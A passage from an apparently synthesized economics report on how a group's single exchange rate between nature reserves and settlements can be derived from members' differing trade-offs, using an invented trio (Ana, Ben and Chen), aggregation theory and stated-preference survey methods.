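# Deriving a group's exchange rates between values from members' differing trade-offs

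## What a group's exchange rate is, and the example used throughout

A group's exchange rate between two values is the amount of one that would just make up for losing one unit of the other, as judged by the group when it bargains as a single party. Groups need such a rate when they send someone to negotiate over things that their members care about and cannot have in full. For example, a government may have to decide how much forest to keep and how much to farm, and a union may be able to win higher pay or safer shifts but not both. Members often agree on what matters but not on how much it matters. One member would give up a wetland for ten new homes, while another would do so only for a hundred, but their negotiator has to give one answer to each offer.

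Several fields are relevant to turning many exchange rates into one. Welfare economists ask when one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Social choice theorists study rules that turn many people's rankings into one decision, and mechanism designers look for rules that still work when people have reasons to lie. Psychologists have studied how people trade off things they care about, including which trades they refuse to consider.

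### Values and the rates between them

A value here is anything a person cares about and would like more of. Economists use the word "good" just as broadly. *Doing the best you can*, a unit of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, counts free time and clean air as goods, along with things people buy in shops.

An exchange rate is the amount of one value that a person would need to gain to make up exactly for losing one unit of another. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. CORE Econ's example is an invented worker, Karim, who has 20 hours of free time a day and €250 to spend. He would feel equally well off with 19 hours and €282, so at that point his rate is €32 for an hour. This rate measures only how Karim trades free time against money, not how content he is with his life or how badly he needs the money.

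### Why a group that shares values still needs a rate

Suppose every member of a group wants more of two values. Their negotiator can safely accept an offer that brings more of both and refuse one that brings less of both. But the other side wants something too, so most offers bring more of one value and less of the other. The negotiator can't judge these offers from a list of the group's shared values.

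*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gave that name to exchanges that become possible because people hold different moral views. In Ord's main example, Victoria, a vegetarian for the animals' sake, starts giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and in return her friend Paul, who cares about the poor and thinks that animals don't count morally, stops eating meat. Both think the world is better for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, extends the idea to whole groups with different moral outlooks, and suggests that superintelligent AI delegates could spend abundant time searching for deals that benefit both sides. Victoria and Paul can each judge a deal by their own feelings, but a group has no feelings to consult and its members would disagree about which deals to accept, so it needs a numerical exchange rate. Such a rate could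 be as explicit as the one in another of Ord's examples, where a donor pledges up to $6,000 to a charity and agrees to cancel each dollar against 0.8 dollars pledged to an opposing charity, and a website could then match pledges automatically.

Trades of this sort already happen over nature. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc describes that swap in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* and then uses a difference in marginal rates of substitution to explain why Norway pays to keep Brazilian rainforest standing. Both countries may value the forest, but Norway would give up more of other things for it. "Norway" and "Brazil" are shorthand, since citizens within each country have different rates and somebody still has to negotiate for each country.

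The delegate is the person or AI system that bargains with outsiders for the group, as a union's negotiator does in pay talks. The mandate is the instruction on which deals the delegate may accept. "Sign nothing below a 3 percent raise" is a mandate, though many mandates leave the delegate a range to work within.

The disagreement point is what each side gets if they make no deal. For someone selling a house, it might be keeping the house. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, a founding paper of the mathematical theory of bargaining, measured each side's gains from that point. Ord applies the same test, under which a party refuses any deal that would leave it worse off than having no deal. Sometimes having no deal means a fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want wild ecosystems left as they are, competing for control of the future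 with animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild even if that means losing most habitats. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, and scores a win at 100 and a loss at 0, its disagreement point is worth 50. A compromise that spares the animals and places that the ecologists care about most might be worth 60 to each side.

### Ana, Ben and Chen

The example used throughout this report is an invented group of three people who care about two values, nature reserves and settlements (places for people to live). To give up one unit of reserve, Ana needs 1 unit of settlement in return, Ben needs 2 and Chen needs 9. The size of a unit doesn't matter as long as everyone uses the same one. If the group counted settlement in units a tenth the size, the three rates would be 10, 20 and 90, but the members' preferences would be the same.

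An outsider offers 500 units of settlement for 100 units of reserve, which is 5 for 1. The outsider would offer as much as 6 for 1 if pressed. If the delegate rejects the offer, the group keeps its reserves and gets no new settlements. This outcome is the group's disagreement point, and it counts as zero for every member.

The members also have private credits that they can pay one another. Each member values one unit of settlement at one credit. Ana therefore values what comes in at 500 credits and what goes out at 100, so she ends up 400 credits ahead. The same calculation for Ben and Chen gives the following results.

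| Member | Exchange rate (settlement per unit of reserve) | Settlement needed for 100 units of reserve | Worth of the offer, at 5 for 1 (credits) | Worth at the outsider's limit, 6 for 1 (credits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 100 | +400 | +500 |
| Ben | 2 | 200 | +300 | +400 |
| Chen | 9 | 900 | −400 | −300 |

Better bargaining would reduce Chen's loss but not eliminate it, because Chen breaks even at 900 units of settlement and the outsider will never give more than 600.

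Credits record what a member would pay. Much of the theory of bargaining and group choice works instead with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a numerical scale built from a person's choices among lotteries. Nash illustrates it with a Mr. Smith, who might expect a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. On Smith's scale the coin toss must sit halfway between the two cars. More generally, a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise has utility

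p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B).

Suppose Smith is indifferent between getting a Buick for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of a Cadillac and a 30 percent chance of no car. If we set no car at 0 and the Cadillac at 100, the Buick is at 70. If we set them at 10 and 30 instead, the Buick is at 24. Both scales describe Smith's choices equally well, so the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Nash set the zero at the disagreement point, but this leaves the unit arbitrary, so a 70 on Smith's scale can't simply be added to a 70 on a neighbor's.

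Nash allowed money to stand in for utility when the sums are small enough that each extra dollar matters about as much as the last, and the credits in the example rely on the same assumption. This makes each member's own gains and losses easy to add up, though a credit may still matter more to one member than to another. Ana gains 400 credits and Chen loses 400, but deciding whether Chen's loss is larger than Ana's gain requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about two people's gains and losses that can't be made from the credit figures.

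### Rates change with the size of the deal

The figures 1, 2 and 9 hold only for small changes. The less of a value people have left, the more they usually want in return for giving up another unit. Karim wants €32 to give up his twentieth hour of free time, but when he has 16 hours left he wants €94 for the next one. To go from 20 hours to 15 he needs €290 in total, whereas five times his first price is only €160.

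Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2026), in *Complementarity Preferences*, measured how steeply such rates climb when the value is nature. About 1,500 people, a representative online sample from Germany, each made 30 choices about how to divide a budget between keeping money and planting trees, while the researchers varied the budget and the price of trees. They then fitted a formula to each person's choices:

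rate = k × (C / E)^η

Here C is the amount of ordinary consumption, E is the amount of nature, k is a constant that reflects how much weight the person gives to each, and η (eta) is the steepness. If η is 0, the rate never changes, and if η is 1, it doubles when nature halves. The median person's η was about 2.5, so halving nature multiplies the rate by 5.7. The estimates of η were similar whether the choices were hypothetical or had real consequences, which is some reassurance that people weren't just answering to look good.

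Trees in Germany differ from settlements and reserves, but the formula shows how the size of the group's reserve could affect someone like Ben. Suppose his η is 2.5 and the group owns 1,000 units of reserve. Selling 100 of them raises his rate from 2 to about 2.6, so he needs roughly 228 units of settlement in return instead of 200, and he still likes the offer. If the group owns only 200 units, the same sale raises his rate past 11, higher than Chen's starting figure, and he needs nearly 490. That removes almost all of his gain of 300, even without counting the new settlements, which make nature relatively scarcer still. The running example therefore assumes that 100 units is a small part of what the group owns.

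People also differ greatly in steepness, so describing a group by its average member can be misleading. In an illustration where consumption exceeds nature by a tenth, Drupp and colleagues found that a population of identical people, all with the average η of about 6, would have a rate of 2.00. With the actual spread of η, the average rate was 4.62. The same formula gives the median person a rate of only about 1.4. A small number of people with extremely steep rates pull the average up, and the researchers had to leave out values of η above 50 to keep it from becoming extremely large. People can reasonably disagree about how much influence such members should have on a group's rate, and the data can't settle the question.

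Scarcity usually raises the rate, but not always. Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller (2025), in *Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods*, point out that people's willingness to pay for a little more of a species need not fall as the species becomes abundant. It may even rise, particularly if the species saves people money they would otherwise spend protecting themselves from some harm. So it is worth asking delegates whether a particular rate climbs with scarcity.

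Rates can change even when nobody trades. Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems*, propose that governments raise their estimates of what people would pay for nature each year, by an elasticity multiplied by the gap between the growth of consumption and the growth of nature's services. With their suggested default elasticity of 1, and incomes growing by 2 percent a year, the estimate for an unchanged forest doubles in about 35 years. A mandate that quotes a fixed rate therefore needs to be dated.

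### What the example leaves open

Even if the rates stay fixed, it is unclear which one the delegate should use to judge the offer of 500 for 100. If the group's rate is below 5, the offer is worth taking. If it is between 5 and 6, the delegate should hold out for a better price, and if it is above 6, no deal with this outsider is worth making. Some members' own rates are below 5 and others are above 6. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi limits how a group's preferences can depend on its members' preferences, but it doesn't determine a rate for Ana, Ben and Chen.

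Somebody also has to decide how to choose the rate. A vote on the offer would go two to one in favor, and adding up the credits gives +300, also in favor. But if every member must consent, Chen can block the sale. Whoever picks the procedure may therefore be picking the outcome, and all three members can see this before they begin.

Another question is what the others owe Chen if the deal goes ahead. Ord warns that a moral trade is only sure to look like an improvement to the people who make it, and that people outside it may think it makes the world worse. Chen belongs to the group but is in roughly the same position as those outsiders, bound by a deal that Chen would have refused. Ana and Ben gain 700 credits between them, so they could cover Chen's loss of 400 and have 300 left. That doesn't settle whether they have to pay, or whether Chen would accept credits for a lost reserve at all.

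## Checking whether the group can be treated as one agent

A delegate who negotiates with one exchange rate treats the group as a single person with settled preferences. Before anyone picks a rate for Ana, Ben and Chen, it is worth checking whether a single rate could describe them, because a group's combined choices can contradict each other even when every member is consistent.

Two members are enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose Ana and Chen have 100 credits between them to spend on reserves and settlements. Ana always spends half of her credits on reserves, and Chen always spends nine tenths. They buy twice, and between the two purchases prices change and most of Ana's credits pass to Chen.

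| | First purchase | Second purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Credits held by Ana and Chen | 75 and 25 | 10 and 90 |
| Price of a unit of reserve | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Price of a unit of settlement | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Units of reserve bought | 60 | 78 |
| Units of settlement bought | 40 | 19 |
| Cost of buying the other purchase's bundle instead | 97 | 96 |

Each time, the pair could have bought the other bundle and had credits left over. A single person who chose this way would be inconsistent, but neither Ana nor Chen has changed their preferences. A delegate who mistook these totals for one person's tastes would pay up to 3 credits to swap the second bundle for the first, and later up to 4 credits to swap back.

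Economists use the term "representative consumer", or "representative agent", for an imagined single chooser whose choices match a group's totals. In *New Developments in Aggregation Economics* (2011), Chiappori and Ekeland trace the question of when one exists back to Antonelli's work of 1886. Terence Gorman gave the best-known answer in papers of 1953 and 1961.

### When it doesn't matter who holds the resources

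Gorman's condition concerns each member's indirect utility, which is the highest utility that the member can reach at prices p with a budget of m. For member i it must have the form

v_i(p, m_i) = a_i(p) + b(p) × m_i

The a part can differ from member to member, but b must be the same for everyone. Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, a set of lecture slides, derives the consequence in a few lines from a standard result called Roy's identity. If the price of reserves rises by one cent, a member who buys 60 units is worse off by about as much as if their budget had shrunk by 60 cents. Dividing the harm from a price rise by the benefit of an extra unit of budget therefore gives the quantity that the member buys. For good g this is

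x_ig = −[∂a_i/∂p_g + (∂b/∂p_g) × m_i] / b(p)

Adding up over members, with M as the total budget, gives

X_g = −[Σ ∂a_i/∂p_g + (∂b/∂p_g) × M] / b(p)

The individual budgets have dropped out, leaving only M. If one credit passes from Ana to Ben, his purchases rise by exactly as much as hers fall.

Conversely, as Chiappori and Ekeland explain, if transfers never change the group's total purchases, every member must divide an extra dollar among the goods in the same way, however rich or poor they are.

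For a group with shared values to be treated as one agent, its members may differ in what they want first but must divide any extra resources the same way. Suppose one member puts the first 60 credits into reserves, another puts the first 60 into settlements, and each splits the rest evenly between the two. With 200 credits each, they spend 130 and 70 on reserves, for a total of 200. If 40 credits move from the second member to the first, they spend 150 and 50, and the total is still 200. But if the second member is left with only 40 credits, all of them go to settlements, and the pair's spending on reserves rises to 210. The total is unaffected by how credits are distributed only while both members can cover their first needs. If it must be unaffected under every possible distribution, members can disagree very little. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*,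 summarize Gorman's 1961 result as leaving essentially two cases. Either members have identical preferences and divide their spending in the same proportions at every budget, or their preferences are quasi-linear, meaning that an extra credit adds the same amount to a member's utility however many credits that member already has.

The credit figures for the outsider's offer apply to the quasi-linear case. Chen wants the same compensation for a lost reserve whether Chen is rich or poor, so the group's total gain doesn't depend on who holds the credits initially. Chiappori and Ekeland point out that this is a strong assumption. Under it, members who always reach efficient decisions can disagree only about how to divide the money. Parents would have to agree on everything from the brand of a new car to how much schooling each child gets. It would also make no difference whether a benefit went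 to the husband or the wife, but there is strong evidence that it does.

### When each member's share of the budget stays fixed

Suppose instead that Ana, Ben and Chen each control a budget and spend fixed shares of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.9 of it on reserves. These shares match their exchange rates of 1, 2 and 9, because someone who spends a share s on reserves has a rate of s / (1 − s) when holding equal amounts of the two values. The three members' preferences fail Gorman's condition, because Chen would spend more of an extra credit on reserves than Ana would.

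The group spends 0.69 of its total budget on reserves when the members' budgets are equal, and 0.74 when Chen holds half and Ana and Ben hold a quarter each. When the group has equal amounts of the two values, these shares give group rates of about 2.2 and 2.9. Chen would need to hold almost four fifths of the credits, with Ana and Ben splitting the rest, for the group rate to reach 5 and make the outsider's offer unattractive.

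While the budget shares stay put, though, the three do behave like one person, who spends 0.69 of the total on reserves at any prices. This is a case of a general result that Eisenberg published in 1961. It covers homothetic preferences, under which a person whose budget doubles buys twice as much of everything. Eisenberg showed that any group of such people, with fixed budgets, has a representative consumer. To find the utility this consumer gets from a bundle, divide the bundle among the members in the way that makes the following product as large as possible:

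(u_1/β_1)^β_1 × (u_2/β_2)^β_2 × … × (u_n/β_n)^β_n

Here u_k is member k's utility from their part of the bundle and β_k is their share of the total budget. A member with a larger budget has a larger exponent and so more influence on the group's preferences.

That maximization is usually hard to carry out. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, found an easier route through expenditure functions. E_k(p) is the least that member k must spend, at prices p, to reach one unit of utility. The group's expenditure function then satisfies

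ln E_group(p) = Σ β_k × ln E_k(p)

so combining preferences reduces to taking a weighted average of logarithms. For someone with fixed spending shares, ln E is s × ln(price of reserves) + (1 − s) × ln(price of settlements). Averaging the three members' functions gives another function of the same form, in which s is the average of their shares, or 0.69.

Other kinds of preference change form when averaged. In the original example, each member's exchange rate is fixed, so each spends everything on whichever value is the better buy. If a unit of reserve costs less than 1 unit of settlement, all three buy reserves. Ana switches to settlements when the price rises above 1, and Ben when it rises above 2. Between 2 and 9, a group with equal budgets therefore spends a third of its money on reserves. Above 9 nobody buys any. The group still has a representative consumer, but no fixed exchange rate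 could produce those steps in spending. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that, with two goods, averaging people with fixed rates can produce any homothetic preference under which the goods are substitutes.

The representative consumer can also be a poor guide to whether members are better off. In an example from Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, a group with a budget of 3 spends a third of it on one good and two thirds on another. The first good's price then rises from 1 to 32, while the second's falls from 64 to 32. If everyone has the same preferences, the group loses the equivalent of 1.5. But the same purchases could come from two people, one who wants only the first good and one who wants only the second. The first person then loses slightly less than 1 and the second gains 2, so together they gain 33/32. (The paper prints 63/32, which doesn't match its formula.) *Revealed Preference and Aggregation*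 (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2015) quotes Gorman's view that the representative consumer might be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable". Chiappori and Ekeland mention examples in which a reform pleases the representative consumer and harms every actual member.

### Shared goods, risk and time

Gorman and Eisenberg studied people who buy things for themselves, whereas the members of a group that owns a reserve together all get the same reserve. Jackson and Yariv cover both cases. They start with a family of utility functions, V(x, a), where x is an outcome and a is a trait on which members differ, such as patience or dislike of risk. They then ask whether a weighted sum of the members' utilities could itself be one person's utility function from that family.

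When each member has a private allocation, the group can be treated as one agent only if V = c · x + h(a), with the same c for everyone. Since c fixes the exchange rates between goods, all members must have the same rates. When everyone shares the same outcome, the condition is looser, and V need only have the form h(a) × f(x) + g(x). Ana, Ben and Chen satisfy this if their rates are fixed and they share whatever the group owns. In their case, g is the amount of settlement, f is the amount of reserve and h is the member's exchange rate. The representative's rate is then a weighted average of 1, 2 and 9, which is 4 if the weights are equal, though choosing the weights is a separate problem.

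Even this looser condition fails for most of the utility functions that economists use. In Jackson and Yariv's example, each person's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of dislike of gambles, stays the same at every level of reward. If some members are more risk-averse than others, the group's risk aversion changes with the size of the reward, so the group is unlike any of its members.

The same problem arises with the steepness of people's rates for nature, which Drupp and colleagues measured. If two members both have a rate of 1 today, with steepness 1 and 3, and the group rate is the average of theirs, then halving the amount of nature raises their rates to 2 and 8, and the group rate to 5. Halving it again raises their rates to 4 and 64, and the group rate to 34. The first halving multiplied the group rate by 5 and the second by 6.8, so a delegate who fitted a single steepness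 to the first deal would accept too little in exchange for nature in the second.

Differences in patience are a more serious problem, because they lead the group to reverse its own decisions. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) illustrates this with a couple, Constantine and Patience. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. The couple adds up their utilities to choose between 10 units today and 15 tomorrow. The first option scores 20 and the second 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the scores are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When the day arrives, they face the original choice again and take the 10.

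Other methods besides adding up utilities have this problem. Jackson and Yariv prove that if members discount the future differently, a group utility function that respects unanimous preferences must either be inconsistent over time or follow one member's preferences alone. Voting leads to cycles unless the options are severely limited. In their laboratory experiments, participants chose payment streams for other people whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of the participants leaned toward the present as Constantine and Patience do, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

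The couple reverses its plan only because it restarts the count of the delay each day. If it kept counting from the original date, the scores on the following day would still be 13 and 13.35, and it would wait. But Constantine's influence would then shrink quickly, and by the tenth day Patience's utility would count about 110 times as much as his. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, recommends describing such a decision maker by a sequence of utility functions instead of a single one.

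### Testing a real group

A group can check its records without assuming a formula for anyone's utility. The simplest check uses only prices and the group's total purchases, and looks for contradictions like the one between Ana and Chen's two bundles, including those that run through a chain of purchases. Economists call the rule against these contradictions the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Totals that satisfy it could have come from a single consistent chooser, though that chooser's happiness may be unrelated to the members'.

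Cherchye and colleagues developed a stricter check that uses each member's purchases. For every member, and every pair of dates s and t, it must be possible to find utility levels u that satisfy

u_s ≤ u_t + (1/b_t) × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, both at date t's prices)

The number 1/b_t is the utility of an extra unit of money at date t. It can change over time but must be the same for all members on any one date. Linear programming can determine whether such numbers exist. If no two dates have exactly proportional prices, records that pass this test are compatible with Gorman's condition.

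In *Gorman revisited*, Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2013) applied the check to 342 Spanish couples, using five quarterly records of what each couple spent on 15 kinds of goods. Individually, 326 of the households were consistent, but those 326 failed the check as a group. Sorting them by characteristics such as age, schooling and number of children produced 34 groups with more than one household, and all 34 failed, including some with just two households. The researchers found that the smallest number of groups into which the households could be divided so that every group passed was between 90 and 103. The largest passing group they could build had 19 households.

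These failures carry some weight because the check is lenient. With only five records per household, a set of numbers that fits is easy to find. Still, grocery and petrol bills are only indirect evidence about a group that trades off two values, which has fewer ways to disagree. But the Spanish data suggest that picking members of similar age and background won't make a group behave as one agent.

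### What to do when the group fails

One remedy is to fix each member's share of the resources. The group could agree, for example, that each member controls a third of the total and receives a third of the proceeds of every deal. If members also have homothetic preferences, Eisenberg's result then applies. Side payments can change these shares, though. Suppose each member of the running example has a budget of 1,000 credits, and Ana and Ben pay Chen 200 each to make up for a lost reserve. Chen's share of the total rises from a third to nearly a half, and the group rate for the next deal rises from 2.2 to 2.7.

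A more flexible version, which Chiappori and Ekeland credit to Paul Samuelson, lets the shares vary but has the group redistribute resources after every change to maximize an index of members' utilities. A group that does this behaves as one agent, whatever its members' preferences. But the members first have to agree on how much each person's utility counts in the index.

The group can also limit what the delegate may trade. If all deals are small, members' rates barely change from one to the next. If every deal delivers everything on the same date, differences in patience don't matter. The group only has to meet Jackson and Yariv's looser condition if the delegate trades just those things that all members share. With these limits, the group gives up large or long-term deals, which may be the most valuable.

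Otherwise the group can accept a rate that changes with the distribution of resources. Muellbauer's *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer* (1976) works out when a group behaves like one consumer whose budget is calculated from the whole distribution of incomes, not just the total. In the versions that economists usually fit to data, members still need very similar preferences, so this approach is more useful for a group divided by wealth than for one divided by values. *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) finds a similar limit in automated exchanges that set prices by a fixed formula. If two traders facing the same price want different mixes of two assets, no fixed utility function reproduces their combined holdings from every starting point.

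To use a changing rate, Ana, Ben and Chen could simply instruct the delegate to calculate the group's spending share s from current budgets and set the rate at s / (1 − s), adjusted for how much of each value the group owns. The delegate would need an up-to-date record of each member's holdings. Outsiders who want to buy reserves cheaply would also have a reason to propose deals that leave more of the group's resources with Ana.

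## Asking members what they would trade

Before a group can use figures like 1, 2 and 9, someone has to find each member's rate. For values such as nature reserves, that usually means asking members, because people rarely buy or sell reserves. Economists call these ways of asking stated-preference methods. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) describes them as the only known way to estimate what many public goods are worth to people, including places they care about but never visit. By 2011 there were at least 7,500 such studies.

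The methods have been controversial since the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989. Exxon's consultants argued that surveys couldn't reliably measure this kind of loss. In response, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel of experts, whose 1993 guidelines led to much research on errors in survey answers.

### Four kinds of question

In contingent valuation, a surveyor asks members whether they would vote for a particular change at a particular cost. For example, the surveyor might ask, "Protecting another 10 units of reserve would cost you 50 credits. Would you vote for it?" A yes means a unit of reserve is worth at least 5 credits to that member, so Chen would say yes, and Ana and Ben would say no. Repeating the question at other prices narrows down the member's value for a unit of reserve. Similar questions about settlements give a value for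 those, and dividing the reserve value by the settlement value gives the member's exchange rate.

In a discrete choice experiment, people compare whole packages, so the questions don't need a price in credits. For example, a member might choose between Plan A, which keeps all the reserves and builds nothing, and Plan B, which gives up 100 units of reserve for 200 units of settlement. Each member sees many such pairs with different amounts.

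Person trade-offs come from health research. They ask how many outcomes of one kind have the same social value as a given number of another, according to *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, the plan for a study of how people value health gains for children. In the version used in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, respondents compared two programs and said which had done more for the population's health. One had saved 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness, and the other had saved between 1,500 and 10,000 people from an illness that was lifelong but not fatal. Someone who picks the first program over 3,000 cases of the lifelong illness, but not over 5,000, has an exchange rate of between 3 and 5 cases per death. Because these questions ask what is better overall rather than what the respondent would personally give up, they may suit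 members who see their values as moral ones.

The quickest method, and the easiest to misread, is a direct importance rating: "Divide 100 points between reserves and settlements to show how much each matters to you." Some members will have a value they won't trade and will refuse to answer any of these questions about it. They need separate treatment.

What the options describe matters in any survey format. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues criticize surveys that ask which of two patients should get an organ, because such surveys mix up what people want from a system with how the system should achieve it. They instead showed 26 people the overall results of two imaginary transplant systems, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and how far hearts had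 to travel. A delegate could likewise ask members what they want the group to end up with, and leave the choice of buyers and contracts out of the survey.

### Turning choices into a rate

People don't answer perfectly consistently, especially when two packages are close, so researchers fit a model of how likely each answer is. The usual one is the logit model. It gives each package a score,

V = b_R × reserve + b_S × settlement

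and assumes that the probability of choosing B over A is

1 / (1 + e^−(V_B − V_A))

If the scores are equal, the member is equally likely to choose either option. The coefficients b_R and b_S measure how much one more unit of each value adds to the score, so the member's exchange rate is b_R / b_S.

Suppose that Ben answers many questions about giving up 100 units of reserve, with these invented results:

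| Settlement offered for 100 units of reserve | How often Ben accepts | Log-odds of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | −0.5 |
| 200 | 50% | 0 |
| 500 | 82% | 1.5 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of acceptances divided by the share of refusals, and in a logit model they equal the difference in scores. Each extra 100 units of settlement adds 0.5, so b_S is 0.005. Extending the line back to an offer of 0 gives log-odds of −1, so losing 100 units of reserve lowers Ben's score by 1 point, and b_R is 0.01. His rate is 0.01 / 0.005 = 2. Real answers don't fit a line this exactly, so researchers use statistical software to find the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely.

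The size of each coefficient also depends on how carefully Ben answered. If he had been more distracted, both might have been half as large, and he would have accepted the offer of 500 only 68 percent of the time, but his rate would still be 2. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, recommends comparing these ratios across surveys because they avoid this problem. A ratio can be unstable, though, when its denominator is small. If the data are consistent with any b_S from 0.001 to 0.003, Ben's rate could be anything from 3.3 to 10.

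Each member needs a separate model, because fitting one model to everybody's answers produces a single rate for the group before anyone has decided how much each member should count.

Separate models require enough answers from each person. Zilberstein and colleagues limited the number of questions by using the previous answers to choose each new one, so that its answer would rule out as many remaining possibilities as it could. Participants needed about 40 questions on average to determine their weights on six objectives, with a range of 17 to 74. In simulations, 250 randomly chosen questions weren't enough. A group with only two values should need far fewer questions.

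The researchers then asked each person ten more questions to test the fitted weights, which predicted 75.8 percent of the answers. Most of the wrong predictions were near-ties, and allowing a small margin of error raised the figure to 91.2 percent. Any group can run the same check by leaving a few of each member's answers out of the fitting and then predicting them.

### What people say and what they pay

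People often say they would pay more for something than they actually pay. Researchers call this hypothetical bias and measure it by comparing answers to hypothetical questions with payments in real transactions. Three reviews give rather different figures for its size. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, a 2003 working paper published as an article in 2005) covered both public and private goods. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covered only private goods. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) included health, the environment and other sectors.

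| Review | Comparisons | Hypothetical payment divided by real payment |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 | 1.21 on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 1.35 (median), 2.60 (mean) |
| Kanya and colleagues, simple average | 84 | 3.2 |
| Kanya and colleagues, weighted by precision | 54 | 1.79 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the reviews average. A few studies found enormous gaps, which pull up a mean but barely affect a median, so Murphy and colleagues have two very different figures for the same data. Their median is close to the one in Foster and Burrows' review. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that Foster and Burrows found a median hypothetical value as much as 39 percent above the real one across 77 studies. Kanya and colleagues' figure also drops from 3.2 to 1.79 in an analysis that gives more weight to precise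 comparisons and leaves out those without a usable standard error.

The ratio also varies by type of good. The simple average across all sectors was 3.2, but the ratio was only 1.75 for health goods such as mosquito nets and spectacles, based on just nine comparisons, and 5.99 for the environment. In one study of protecting rainforest, women said on average that they would give $27.97 but gave $3.23, while men said $72.22 and gave $6.14.

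Some of the measured bias also comes from using different methods to measure hypothetical and real values. Murphy and colleagues re-examined a review by List and Gallet, which had found that people overstate their values by a factor of about three when the question is hypothetical. That review included two ratios above 25 from a single study, which had used an open question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones. Murphy and colleagues counted only studies that used the same method for both. In Kanya and colleagues' review, about a quarter of all comparisons and 90 percent of those in health mixed methods.

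The reviews seem to contradict each other about which questions work best, but both are compatible with simple yes-or-no questions doing fairly well. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people choose between options than when they name a figure. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, mainly choice experiments, overstate by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions. These results are compatible because the first review counts a yes-or-no question about a single price as a choice, while the second counts it as a direct question.

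If a member overstates the worth of both values by the same factor, the exchange rate doesn't change. Figures by sector suggest that the factor sometimes differs. In their weighted analysis, Kanya and colleagues put the ratio of hypothetical to actual payments at 1.85 for environmental goods and 1.25 for goods outside health and the environment. If those figures applied to reserves and settlements, an exchange rate calculated from hypothetical payments would be about 1.5 times the rate calculated from actual payments.

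Correcting the answers afterward is risky because the result depends so much on the correction. Suppose 9 were only Chen's survey answer, and Chen had overstated the worth of reserves but not of settlements. Dividing by 1.35 gives 6.7, so Chen would still refuse the outsider's best price of 6. Dividing by 1.79 gives 5.0, so Chen would be indifferent to the current offer. Dividing by 2, as the NOAA panel suggested, gives 4.5, and dividing by 3.2 gives 2.8. Chen would want to sell in both cases.

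It is better to reduce the bias during the survey. Haghani and colleagues reviewed the options for choice experiments, which include warning people that respondents tend to overstate, having them swear to answer truthfully, reminding them of their budgets, and asking how certain they are of each answer. The evidence is mixed on individual techniques but favorable overall, and the researchers recommend using at least one in every choice experiment. A group can also check for the bias by offering members a small real purchase, such as an extra unit of reserve paid for in credits, and comparing what they do with what they said.

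### When the answers have consequences

Johnston and colleagues care most about whether respondents have a reason to tell the truth. One requirement is that respondents believe their answers might influence the decision and that they will have to pay if the change goes ahead. Johnston and colleagues endorse the NOAA panel's advice to present the question as an advisory referendum, and they criticize official guidance that still allows open-ended questions such as "How much would you pay?"

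Consequences are necessary but not sufficient, because they also give people a reason to answer strategically. Suppose the delegate will use the average of the three members' stated rates. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 4, and the delegate accepts the outsider's offer of 5. But Chen doesn't want a deal at 5, and if Chen exaggerates by saying 16 instead of 9, the average rises to 6.3 and no deal is possible.

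Chen can't do this in a single yes-or-no vote on the actual offer, because the most Chen can do is vote no. But one vote shows only whether each member's rate is above or below 5. If the delegate estimates rates from a long series of votes, Chen can again push up the estimate by rejecting offers Chen is willing to accept.

Schmidt and Bijmolt describe a way around the problem for private purchases. Researchers carry out one of a respondent's choices, picked at random, so the respondent does best to answer each question as if it were the only one. *Demand and willingness-to-pay for bed nets in Tanzania* also argues that people reveal more of their true preferences when they know their choices can commit them to spending their own money. A group could use the same method for a shared reserve by picking one package at random and deciding on it by the members' votes. The method stops protecting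 against exaggeration if the group also uses the answers to set a rate for future deals. Other remedies limit exaggeration directly, for example by making stronger answers use more of a member's credits, as quadratic surveys do.

### How the question can change the rate

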